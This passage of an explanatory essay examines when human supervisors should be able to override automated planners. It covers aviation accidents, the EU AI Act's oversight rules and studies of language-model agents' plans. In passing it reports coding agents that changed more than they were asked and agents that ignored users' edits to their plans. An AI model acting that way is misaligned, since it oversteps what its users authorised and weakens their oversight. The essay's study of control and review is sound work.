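The machines' behavior while they wait may matter more than how long they wait. The OPS-USERS vehicles keep following their last approved plan, and an aircraft with enough fuel can circle. But a car that stops in a junction blocks traffic, including ambulances and other cars that are waiting for help. According to Smith, a system that pauses in a live lane when a human driver would not arguably belongs in a lower category of automation than one that keeps moving safely or reaches a safe state by itself.

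Another option is to let one answer serve many machines. If a thousand cars send requests about the same power cut, a supervisor could enter the outage once for the whole fleet instead of approving a thousand crossings. Waymo's update similarly gives every car the same information about an outage. It should reduce requests during the next power cut, but it won't necessarily help with a flood or an earthquake. A wrong instruction to the whole fleet could also endanger every car that follows it, whereas wrongly approving a single crossing endangers only one.

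## When should a supervisor be prevented from changing a plan?

A supervisor who is free to repair a bad plan is also free to override a good one. Near Überlingen in 2002, 71 people died after a crew flew against the instructions of a collision-avoidance system that was working properly. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, by contrast, 346 people died after crews failed to overcome a faulty automatic function in time. The automation in these accidents looked only seconds ahead, but its designers, like those of a route planner, had to decide when the person should have final authority.

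### Two good plans over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were on course to collide at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both had TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision is close. The two TCAS computers coordinate their first instructions so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

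In the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), German investigators reconstructed the last minute from the flight recorders and radio traffic:

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 43 | An air traffic controller in Zurich tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, just as the Tupolev starts down |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS says "climb", and the pilot in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
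| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent by radio, but the controller misses the message |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, both still descending |

Either plan could have kept the aircraft apart. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction would have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. TCAS had also given the crews complementary instructions, which should have separated the aircraft if both crews had obeyed. But the Tupolev crew followed the controller's plan and the Boeing crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

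The Tupolev's crew had some reason to trust the controller. He gave his instruction before TCAS issued its own, and he repeated it. The crew's operations manual prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS, but it also described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions. International guidance left pilots free to use their best judgement. The crew also hadn't practised with TCAS in a simulator, because their simulators didn't have it.

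The controller knew less than the crew supposed. He was working alone at two workstations, and maintenance had disabled a visual warning that would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision. He could not see the TCAS instructions, and he told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right when it was to their left.

The BFU accepted that the pilot should in principle make the final decision, but observed that a pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give." It recommended that pilots obey TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise, and never manoeuvre opposite to its instruction. However, pilots need not follow a TCAS instruction that would itself endanger the aircraft.

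The Tupolev's change of plan also ruined the plan for the Boeing. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS's instructions, but once the Tupolev was descending too, the instruction to descend faster brought the two aircraft closer in height. TCAS could reverse its instructions only if, among other conditions, there was a height difference of more than 100 feet in the new direction, and the two aircraft were at almost the same height as they descended. A planner that coordinates several vehicles can therefore be brittle because it relies on everyone to follow the plan.

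### An override that took too long

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added a function called MCAS to counteract this. When a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia in October 2018. The left angle-of-attack sensor was reading about 20 degrees higher than the right one, and MCAS, the plane's automated flight control software, pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots reversed this with switches on their control wheels. Five seconds after they stopped, MCAS pushed the nose down again. This happened more than 20 times in six minutes, until the pilots no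 longer fully countered it.

The pilots had another override available throughout, a pair of cutout switches that disconnect the stabilizer's motor. A different crew had used them the day before, when the same aircraft had the same fault. The captain switched the motor off, switched it back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and switched it off for the rest of the flight. The crew then adjusted the stabilizer by hand and landed.

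According to ThePrint, Boeing expected pilots to recognize a failure within one second and react within three more, but even the crew that landed took three minutes and 40 seconds, 55 times as long, to understand the problem and stop MCAS.

The four-second assumption might have been reasonable if the pilots had faced only one problem. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the stabilizer's movement but not the faulty sensor that caused it. On the real flights, the sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with alerts about airspeed and altitude. The pilots had to work out which of these mattered most. Indonesia's investigators, as quoted by AirInsight, found that the Lion Air crew reacted to the growing force on the control column rather than to MCAS. The investigators considered the crew's slower response understandable.

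The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed in March 2019, apparently did use the cutout switches. But MCAS had already left the aircraft badly out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column to hold the nose up. The recorder data suggest that the switches were no longer in the cutout position about half a minute before impact. MCAS acted again, and the aircraft dived.

Investigators disagree about how much the crew contributed. Ethiopia's final report, summarized in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, gives repeated nose-down commands from MCAS as the probable cause. France's investigators, the BEA (2023), agreed about MCAS but wanted more analysis of the crew's performance, particularly before MCAS activated. Better training might well have helped, but a safety case that requires pilots to diagnose the problem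 correctly in four seconds, amid several misleading alerts, leaves very little room for ordinary human error.

When the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, reviewed the redesigned aircraft, it required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. Boeing's redesign restricts the automation rather than the pilot. MCAS now compares both sensors and acts only once each time the aircraft's angle becomes too steep. Boeing also limited how far MCAS can move the stabilizer, so that pilots can overcome it with the control column.

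### When the pilot has no time left

Some fighter aircraft take control from a pilot who is about to hit the ground. The best-known system is Auto GCAS (Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System), which the US Air Force uses on its F-16s. Pilots can fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are concentrating on a target, are disoriented, or have lost consciousness in a hard turn and cannot respond to a warning.

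Auto GCAS continually compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of terrain heights and calculates the path the aircraft would take if it immediately rolled its wings level and pulled up at about five times the force of gravity. As long as that path clears the terrain with a margin, the system does nothing. It takes over only when this escape is about to become impossible, usually with less than two seconds to spare.

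Suppose an aircraft is diving at 800 feet per second and needs 3,000 feet to pull out, including a safety margin. At 5,000 feet above the ground, it has 2,000 feet to spare, or 2.5 seconds. The pilot may be diving on purpose, so the automatic recovery system waits. When almost all the spare height is gone, the system pulls the aircraft up and then returns control to the pilot. A system that reacted whenever the aircraft pointed at the ground would interrupt many normal attacks, and pilots would probably turn it off.

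The pilot can still cancel the manoeuvre by pressing a switch on the control stick, or turn the system off beforehand. Unlike on the 737 MAX, safety doesn't depend on the pilot using the override. The aircraft recovers even if the pilot is unconscious, and a pilot who knows that the terrain map is wrong can stop the recovery. A disoriented pilot could also cancel it by mistake, but would have to press the switch deliberately in a very short time.

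By May 2020, Auto GCAS had saved ten pilots and nine F-16s, according to a count by the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, reproduced by Defence Blog. More than 600 Air Force F-16s had the system at the time. An earlier report in Air & Space Forces Magazine put the number of pilots at four, and the total has risen further since 2020. Lockheed Martin sells the system, but flight data make it fairly easy to tell that an aircraft was seconds from the ground. The count measures the system's benefit but not how often it intervened needlessly.

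### Four tests

These cases suggest four questions to ask before allowing or blocking a change:

1. Does the person have enough time to understand the situation and act?
2. Does the person have relevant information that the machine lacks?
3. How much harm would a wrong change do?
4. Can someone undo the change before the harm occurs?

| | Überlingen | 737 MAX | Auto GCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | About 35 seconds | Minutes, but with repeated interruptions and misleading alerts | Less than two seconds |
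| Extra information | None that justified disobeying TCAS | A second sensor and other working instruments | Usually none, and the pilot may be unconscious |
| Harm from a wrong change | A collision | Loss of motorized trim and of MCAS's help with handling | A crash |
| Chance to undo it | Only in the first seconds | Good, since pilots can switch the motor back on | None |

The answers support a strict rule for TCAS, an easy way to stop MCAS, and automatic action by Auto GCAS with a deliberate override. But they are easier to give in hindsight, and designers could misapply any of the tests.

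Boeing misapplied the time test by assuming how long pilots would need instead of measuring it under realistic conditions. A realistic test includes all the alarms that accompany the fault and participants who aren't expecting it. Designers also have to allow for people who respond more slowly than the typical pilot. If half of all pilots need more than 20 seconds to diagnose a fault and the aircraft gives them 20, the override will fail half of the time.

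A supervisor who spots a broken leg has information that one with only a funny feeling lacks. The Tupolev crew had an extra message from the controller, but it didn't show that TCAS was wrong. The 737 crews had a working right sensor and could have discovered that the left one was faulty by comparing the two. MCAS could have made the same comparison, and it did after the redesign.

The more harm a wrong override could cause, the fewer we can tolerate. Suppose that one TCAS collision-avoidance instruction in 1,000 is wrong, and that pilots reject half of the wrong instructions and 1 percent of the correct ones. In 10,000 encounters, they would reject about five wrong instructions and 100 correct ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally dangerous, letting pilots override TCAS is worthwhile only if they reject fewer than about one correct instruction in 2,000. This invented example illustrates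 why supervisors should be required to follow a reliable system when mistakes could be catastrophic, even if the system is sometimes wrong.

A supervisor can use a reversible change as an experiment. When the Lion Air captain turned the stabilizer motor back on and saw the fault return, the captain could switch it off again. A missile launch can't be tested this way because it can't be undone. OPS-USERS requires a separate approval for each weapon launch for a similar reason, though that rule restricts the planner rather than the supervisor.

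The tests can conflict. On the 737 MAX, crews could get information that MCAS ignored, which favours an override, but they had too little time to use it. Reducing what the automation could do gave pilots more time and made a slow response survivable. Locking pilots out or simply giving them a switch would not have solved the problem.

The answers can also change during a single flight. In the Texas storm case, while the storms are far ahead, the pilot has time to compare routes, may have heard about new weather, and can turn again later. A needless detour wastes fuel. Once the aircraft is between the storms, turning back may be as dangerous as going on. Designers could likewise let a supervisor change most of a schedule freely but require confirmation for changes to anything due in the next few minutes.

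A serious objection to any lock is that designers who block a change are predicting that the supervisor will have nothing useful to add, and automation is brittle in the situations where designers' predictions are wrong. Auto GCAS is a good candidate for automatic action because its task is narrow, it acts for only a few seconds, and designers can test its model of the aircraft and the ground. Locking a supervisor out of a whole search mission would be much harder to justify. Even for a narrow task, an override that takes deliberate effort is usually better than none.

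### Limited freedom

Most plans can be left partly open to change. One way is to let people make any edit that doesn't break a hard constraint. In the experiment with adjustable weights, three people destroyed targets while their orders forbade it. A constraint that disabled launches during that period would have prevented this without taking away their control over the search.

Passenger jets already have such limits. On the Airbus A320, the flight control software normally prevents pilots from pulling more than about 2.5 times the force of gravity. The Boeing 777 relies more on resistance. Its controls become heavier near the limits, but a pilot can exceed them by using more force. Hard limits protect against panic and clumsiness, but they work well only if the designers chose them correctly. In 1985, the crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747 recovered from a fall of about 30,000 feet by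 pulling around five times the force of gravity, which damaged the aircraft but may have saved it. Supporters of softer limits cite this case, but an aircraft with hard limits might never have fallen so far.

Designers can also have software check an edited plan before anyone carries it out. Suppose an aircraft has 10,000 kilograms of fuel and must land with at least 1,000. If a pilot draws a new route that burns 9,400, the program can reject it and show that the aircraft would land 400 kilograms below the minimum. This works for facts the program can calculate reliably. A warning would be safer than a refusal for judgements such as whether a storm is too close, because the pilot may have information about the storm that the program lacks. Where possible, the check should also use different data or a different model from the planner. Otherwise, it will reject good repairs because of the same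 error that produced the bad plan.

A limit on the size of a change reduces the damage a person can do, but also the good. In Meehl's example, the table gives a 90 percent chance that Professor Glotz will go to the movies. Suppose a forecaster may change this by no more than ten percentage points. With the same scoring as before, where lower is better:

| | Table alone | Free change | Limited change |
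|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Fridays, forecaster has a funny feeling | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Friday with the broken leg | 0.81 | 0 | 0.64 |

The limit keeps a funny feeling from doing much harm, but a forecaster who knows about the broken leg must still predict an 80 percent chance that Glotz will go. Such limits suit planners that make small, frequent errors. They are a poor remedy for brittleness, because a brittle planner is occasionally very wrong and a small correction won't help.

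The forecasting records from supply-chain companies show the same problem. Large changes improved accuracy more than small ones did, so a simple limit on the size of changes would have blocked many of the best changes and kept many of the useless ones. A company could instead let employees make large changes but require a stated reason or a colleague's approval, and check later which kinds of reason were worth acting on. Writing down a reason or getting approval takes time, so this approach would suit weekly sales forecasts far better than decisions made in a cockpit.

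### Why a little control can be better than none

People may reject an automated planner altogether if they can't change its plans at all. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey studied this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (*Management Science*, 2018). They gave people information about high-school students and asked them to predict each student's percentile on a standardized mathematics test. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy, based either on their own forecasts or on those of a statistical model. The researchers told them the model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average.

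In the first experiment, about a third of participants chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. When they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles, about three-quarters chose it. Nearly as many chose it when they could change only ten of the 20 forecasts, but by any amount.

The second experiment varied the size of the permitted adjustment. About 47 percent chose the model when they couldn't adjust its forecasts, compared with around 70 percent when they could adjust them by ten, five or even two percentiles. People wanted some control but seemed to care little about how much. In a third experiment, people who could adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more willing to use the model again.

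People who could modify the model also made more accurate forecasts, mainly because more of them used it. Those limited to adjustments of two percentiles couldn't reduce an average error of 17.5 by more than two, so their adjustments could contribute little. The model was better than most people's own judgement, and being allowed to change it slightly persuaded them to rely on it.

This is a good argument for letting the supervisor make limited changes when they can refuse to use the planner. A dispatcher who can't move a single delivery might go back to drawing up the whole schedule by hand. The argument is weaker when the person has no such choice, as with a pilot whose aircraft has MCAS built in. The experiments also didn't include the gross failures that brittleness produces. A supervisor who relies on a planner because they can make token changes to its plans may be worse off when it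 fails completely, especially if the changes allowed are too small to repair the plan.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act will require providers to design AI systems that the law classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively and intervene while they are in use.

The people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to decide not to use it, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output in a particular case. They also need a stop button or something similar that halts the system in a safe state. Stopping a driverless car in a busy junction might not meet that requirement.

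Article 14 is one of the few laws to mention automation bias by name. It requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware that they may rely too much on the system, particularly when it gives information or recommendations for a human decision. It doesn't limit how often people may accept wrong advice, and it doesn't require providers to measure this. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since the pilots in Layton and colleagues' experiment knew that forecasts can be wrong, and several still accepted the route between the storms.

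Article 14 doesn't appear to guarantee an override in every situation. Its requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. A provider could argue that a two-second lock is safer than an override, though it would need good evidence. For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, the article restricts the supervisor, since generally nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have confirmed it separately.

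These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (*National Law Review*, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to AI systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for recruitment or for dispatching emergency services, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they form part of regulated products, such as medical devices.

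Article 14 won't directly govern most of the machines in this section, because the Act excludes military systems and leaves aircraft and cars mainly to their own safety laws. It more clearly covers a planning program that decides which ambulance goes where. If a caller tells the dispatcher that a bridge is closed, the dispatcher has information the program lacks, can usually act on it in time, and can send a different ambulance if the report turns out to be false. These are all reasons to let the dispatcher override the program, as Article 14 requires.

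The Act also requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not set a minimum time for a decision or limit how many decisions one person may have to make. A dispatcher with 40 calls waiting could therefore have the authority to override the program but no time to do so.

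## Does the argument hold for planners that are learned from data?

The argument holds only in part. Some planners trained on data can now cope with situations that nobody prepared them for, so supervisors can't assume that only people can adapt. But these planners still lack facts that people have, and their plans don't always match what people want. Many write plans in ordinary words, which anyone can edit. In an experiment with 248 people, though, letting users edit plans lowered the plans' average quality.

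### From formulas to sentences

A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and developers usually train it further to follow instructions. An agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype in which an agent writes a plan before it acts. Each step of the plan has a title, details and the name of the program that will carry it out. If a user wants a spreadsheet of new papers on a topic, the first step might be to search an archive and the second to write the file.

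Nobody wrote an objective function for this plan. The model contains a vast number of numerical settings, called weights, but none of them sets the trade-off between fuel and time.

The designers also didn't choose a list of variables. The training text covers merging storms, closed runways and broken legs, so the premise that designers leave things out is weaker than for the flight planner. But somebody still decides which data about today's flight the model receives, and it can't learn the location of this afternoon's storm from its training text.

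Running the planner again can also help. Unlike the flight planner, a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a second try may produce a better plan. It may also produce a worse one, which makes a single good plan weaker evidence that the next will be good.

### What a supervisor can still change

People can still reject a plan, edit it or take manual control when the planner is learned from data. Users of Magentic-UI can rewrite a step, message the agent to ask for a change, or pause it and use its browser themselves. They can also save a plan that worked and reuse it for a similar task, much like a play in Playbook.

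Constraints still apply to learned planners, but less strictly. An optimizer excludes every plan that uses a closed runway, whereas a language model told to "use only the official website" will probably comply but may not. *SAGE* (2026) describes the same problem in planners for household robots, where a rule such as finding an object before picking it up exists only in the text given to the model. It adds a separate program that checks each action against fixed rules and blocks any that break them. This makes constraints strict again, but only those that someone has thought to write as rules.

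SAGE also repairs plans locally. When the researchers made something go wrong partway through a task, SAGE rewrote only the remaining steps. It recovered every time. Methods that rewrote the whole plan did too, but they called the language model 2.4 to 3.3 times as often.

Supervisors lose the most precision when weighting goals against each other. They can write "saving fuel matters more than speed" but can't tell how much more weight the language model will give fuel, or whether writing "much more" would change the plan further. If exact trade-offs matter, it may be better to have the model list the tasks and an optimizer schedule them.

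Designers can also require approval for particular actions. Magentic-UI's developers labelled each type of action as always, never or possibly irreversible. The agent must ask for approval before uploading a file but can scroll down a page without asking. For uncertain cases, such as clicking a button, a second language model decides whether the agent must ask. This follows the principle of protecting what can't be undone, but the uncertain cases depend on another learned system.

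### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, comes close to testing whether machines fail in unforeseen situations. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. The best AI score around the benchmark's release in March 2026 was 0.50 percent, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

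Astra achieved this with the standard harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. This harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. Astra scored 99.9 percent with another harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. In a run with that harness, it needed fewer moves than the typical successful human player on 96 percent of levels.

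These results make it hard to maintain the general premise that machines fail in unforeseen situations. Anyone who relies on it now has to show that it is true of the planner in question.

The game results are much weaker evidence about planning around storms. ARC Prize warns that the games are tightly bounded and deterministic and don't represent the complexity of the real world. A player can try a move, see what happens and expect the same result next time, but a pilot can't fly between two storms to find out whether they merge. The game also contains all the information a player needs, whereas someone planning a flight may learn from a phone call that a runway is closed. The individual games were unfamiliar, but developers had known the format for about six months.

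The gap between the two scores points to a different weakness, since the model and the games were the same and only the surrounding software differed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar jump for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels once the software retained its reasoning and condensed its history.

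More reasoning didn't always improve the score. On the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2 percent with reasoning turned off, 17.5 percent on the low setting and 62.7 percent on the highest. A supervisor who has learned what to expect from a planner may therefore have to relearn this when the settings change, even if the model is the same.

### Two drives on Mars

In December 2025, NASA tried using Anthropic's language model Claude to help plan routes for its Perseverance rover on Mars. The rover followed these routes for 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later. A signal takes about 20 minutes to reach the rover, so engineers have to make any changes before a drive begins.

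Human planners normally study the terrain and set waypoints for the Perseverance rover, usually no more than 100 metres apart. According to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the AI system used orbital images and slope data to identify hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, then plotted a path with waypoints. Engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. NASA JPL says human route planners had no input into the route, and doesn't mention any changes to it.

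Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* says that the engineers made "only minor changes" and gives one example. Images taken from the ground, which Claude hadn't received, gave a clearer view of sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor. The rover's drivers split the route more precisely there than Claude had.

The two accounts aren't fully consistent, since NASA JPL also says that the AI system used the same imagery and data as human planners. Anthropic is probably right that the model lacked some images, because a company promoting its model has little reason to invent a gap in the model's data.

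If so, the change is a small example of Meehl's broken leg. The drivers improved on the plan, or at least tried to, because they had ground images that the planner lacked. Sand is a serious hazard for rovers, and Spirit got permanently stuck in it in 2009. But neither account covers what would have happened on the original route, and engineers could remove the drivers' advantage by giving the model the ground images too.

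The drives also depended on Perseverance's own software, which steers around obstacles between Claude's waypoints. And two successes are very little evidence of reliability. If 30 percent of such routes failed, two drives in a row would still succeed 49 percent of the time.

Anthropic reports that engineers expect this method to halve the time they spend planning routes. The company expects them to use the time saved to fit in more drives, though they could instead use it to review the plans more carefully.

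### When people edit an agent's plan

The Mars drives had no comparison group, but *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) did. In the study, 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. Some could edit the agent's plan before the agent started, some could check and correct each action as it happened, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Three of the initial plans were flawed and three were correct. The table shows how often the agent completed each task correctly.

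| Task | Initial plan | Neither | Editing only | Checking only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | Correct | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
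| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the software could carry out only one action per step, so the second transaction never happened. Splitting the step into two would have solved this. Editing reliably improved the result, yet most people who could edit the plan still failed.

With the alarms, people changed a plan that was already correct, and success fell from 95 to 75 percent when they couldn't also check the actions. Editing lowered plan quality on all three correct plans and on the flawed repair plan. The fall in average plan quality was statistically reliable, but the differences in average success weren't.

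Suppose every flawed plan resembled the currency plan, every correct plan resembled the alarm plan, all failures did equal harm, and nobody checked the actions. Editing would raise the success rate of flawed plans by 10 percentage points and lower that of correct plans by 20, so it would be worthwhile only if more than two-thirds of the plans were flawed. This calculation is pessimistic because editing reduced the success rates of the other correct plans by less.

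The trip to Japan failed even though the plan was correct. While carrying it out, the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, a problem nobody could have found by reading the plan. Checking the agent's actions raised success from 6 to 23 percent. Across the study, about a third of attempts that started from a high-quality plan still ended in a wrong result. A readable plan may therefore reassure a supervisor more than it should.

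Most people trusted the flawed plans. Among those who couldn't edit, 80 to 89 percent trusted the currency plan, which never worked for them. Nearly as many trusted the credit card plan, which led to the right result about three times out of four. The researchers scored any trust in an imperfect plan as a mistake, which makes trust in the credit card plan seem less reasonable than it was.

The study by He and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models. A better model would probably make fewer mistakes for people to repair. Participants had no information beyond the task description, so the study is a good test of whether people can find and fix mistakes in a plan, but not of whether they can contribute information the planner lacks.

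### What extra knowledge adds

Mozannar and colleagues came closer to testing extra knowledge, though with simulated users. They gave their agent 162 questions that can require web searches, reading files or writing code. The agent answered 30.3 percent correctly on its own and 42.6 percent with help from a more capable language model playing the user. It reached 51.9 percent when the simulated user was no more capable than the agent but had a human-written plan for solving each question.

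This result is weaker evidence than it seems that information helps more than intelligence, which the argument for supervisors depends on. When the agent failed to give a final answer, the simulated user gave one instead, and the written plans often contained the answer. The better-informed user supplied the final answer in 18 percent of the tasks. If all of those answers were right, they would account for 18 of the 21.6 percentage points gained.

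The researchers call their results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in whenever they like. That is too optimistic, since real users can also step in when they shouldn't, or fail to when they should. In a separate study with 12 people, one participant noticed that the agent wasn't getting an aquarium's prices from its official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Better displays wouldn't fix this form of automation bias, because the participant had already seen the problem.

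Several participants edited plans to add their own preferences, such as what they wanted to order. Many found that the agent followed its plans faithfully, but three were disappointed that it didn't incorporate their changes. Users of an optimizer can see a rejected task drop out of the schedule, but with a language model, an edit may appear in the plan without affecting what the agent does.

### Changing the plan along the way

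In the study by He and colleagues, nobody could revise the plan once the agent had started. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a research assistant that lets people run one step, look at the result and then change the remaining steps. A researcher might run a search for papers, delete the irrelevant ones and add a new step based on what remains. Either the person or the agent can do each step.

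Sixteen researchers tried the agent in a laboratory study and edited 28 of the 86 steps, about a third. They found it easier to steer than an ordinary chat program, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 compared with 3. Their ratings of ease of use and usefulness didn't differ reliably between the two. These ratings show that people liked being able to redirect the agent, but not that their edits improved the plans. Improvement would be hard to measure because research often has no single right answer.

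Seven of the researchers then used Cocoa in their own projects for a week. They kept more steps for themselves than they had in the laboratory, where they had given nearly everything to the agent, partly out of curiosity. The steps they kept included making strategic decisions, reading closely and developing new ideas. One researcher often kept the last step because it involved the project's main innovation, which nobody had done before.

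### Interventions in everyday work

Companies have begun to publish figures on how often people intervene. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looked at tasks that the company's researchers had given to coding agents and that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* says that these tasks "required" an intervention, which is a stronger claim. OpenAI says that agents still need significant human steering to succeed, especially on complex tasks, but counting interventions can't show which tasks would have failed without them. The figure also covers only successes, so it leaves out any task that failed because of an intervention. An automated classifier judged the outcomes, which adds some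 uncertainty.

The count doesn't explain why people stepped in. A survey of developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) gives some idea. The most common reason, which 65 percent reported, was that a coding agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. Another 54 percent had intervened because the approach was wrong or overcomplicated, and 51 percent because the agent had changed more than they asked. (Respondents could give several reasons.)

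Many of these problems concern what the person wanted, rather than unforeseen events. In this respect, language models resemble the OPS-USERS planner, whose priorities frustrated some operators. However capable a planner becomes, a person will usually know more than it does about their own intentions, unless they explain them fully. The agent could also ask what the person wants. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that agents should stop at points where the work could go in different directions, instead of leaving people to accept or reject the finished result.

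Each of these stops takes a supervisor's time. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was running 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Even if the researchers did nothing but supervise, they would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work.

Agents that seem equally good can also need very different amounts of checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. For both to reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's.

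Human review helps only if reviewers find the faults. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong with no visible sign. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, apparently describing the same experiment, reports that participants felt confident while missing the silent faults, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular errors. For example, someone reviewing a program that calculates delivery times might only check that it produces a timetable, when entering a route whose correct time they already know could reveal a wrong calculation.
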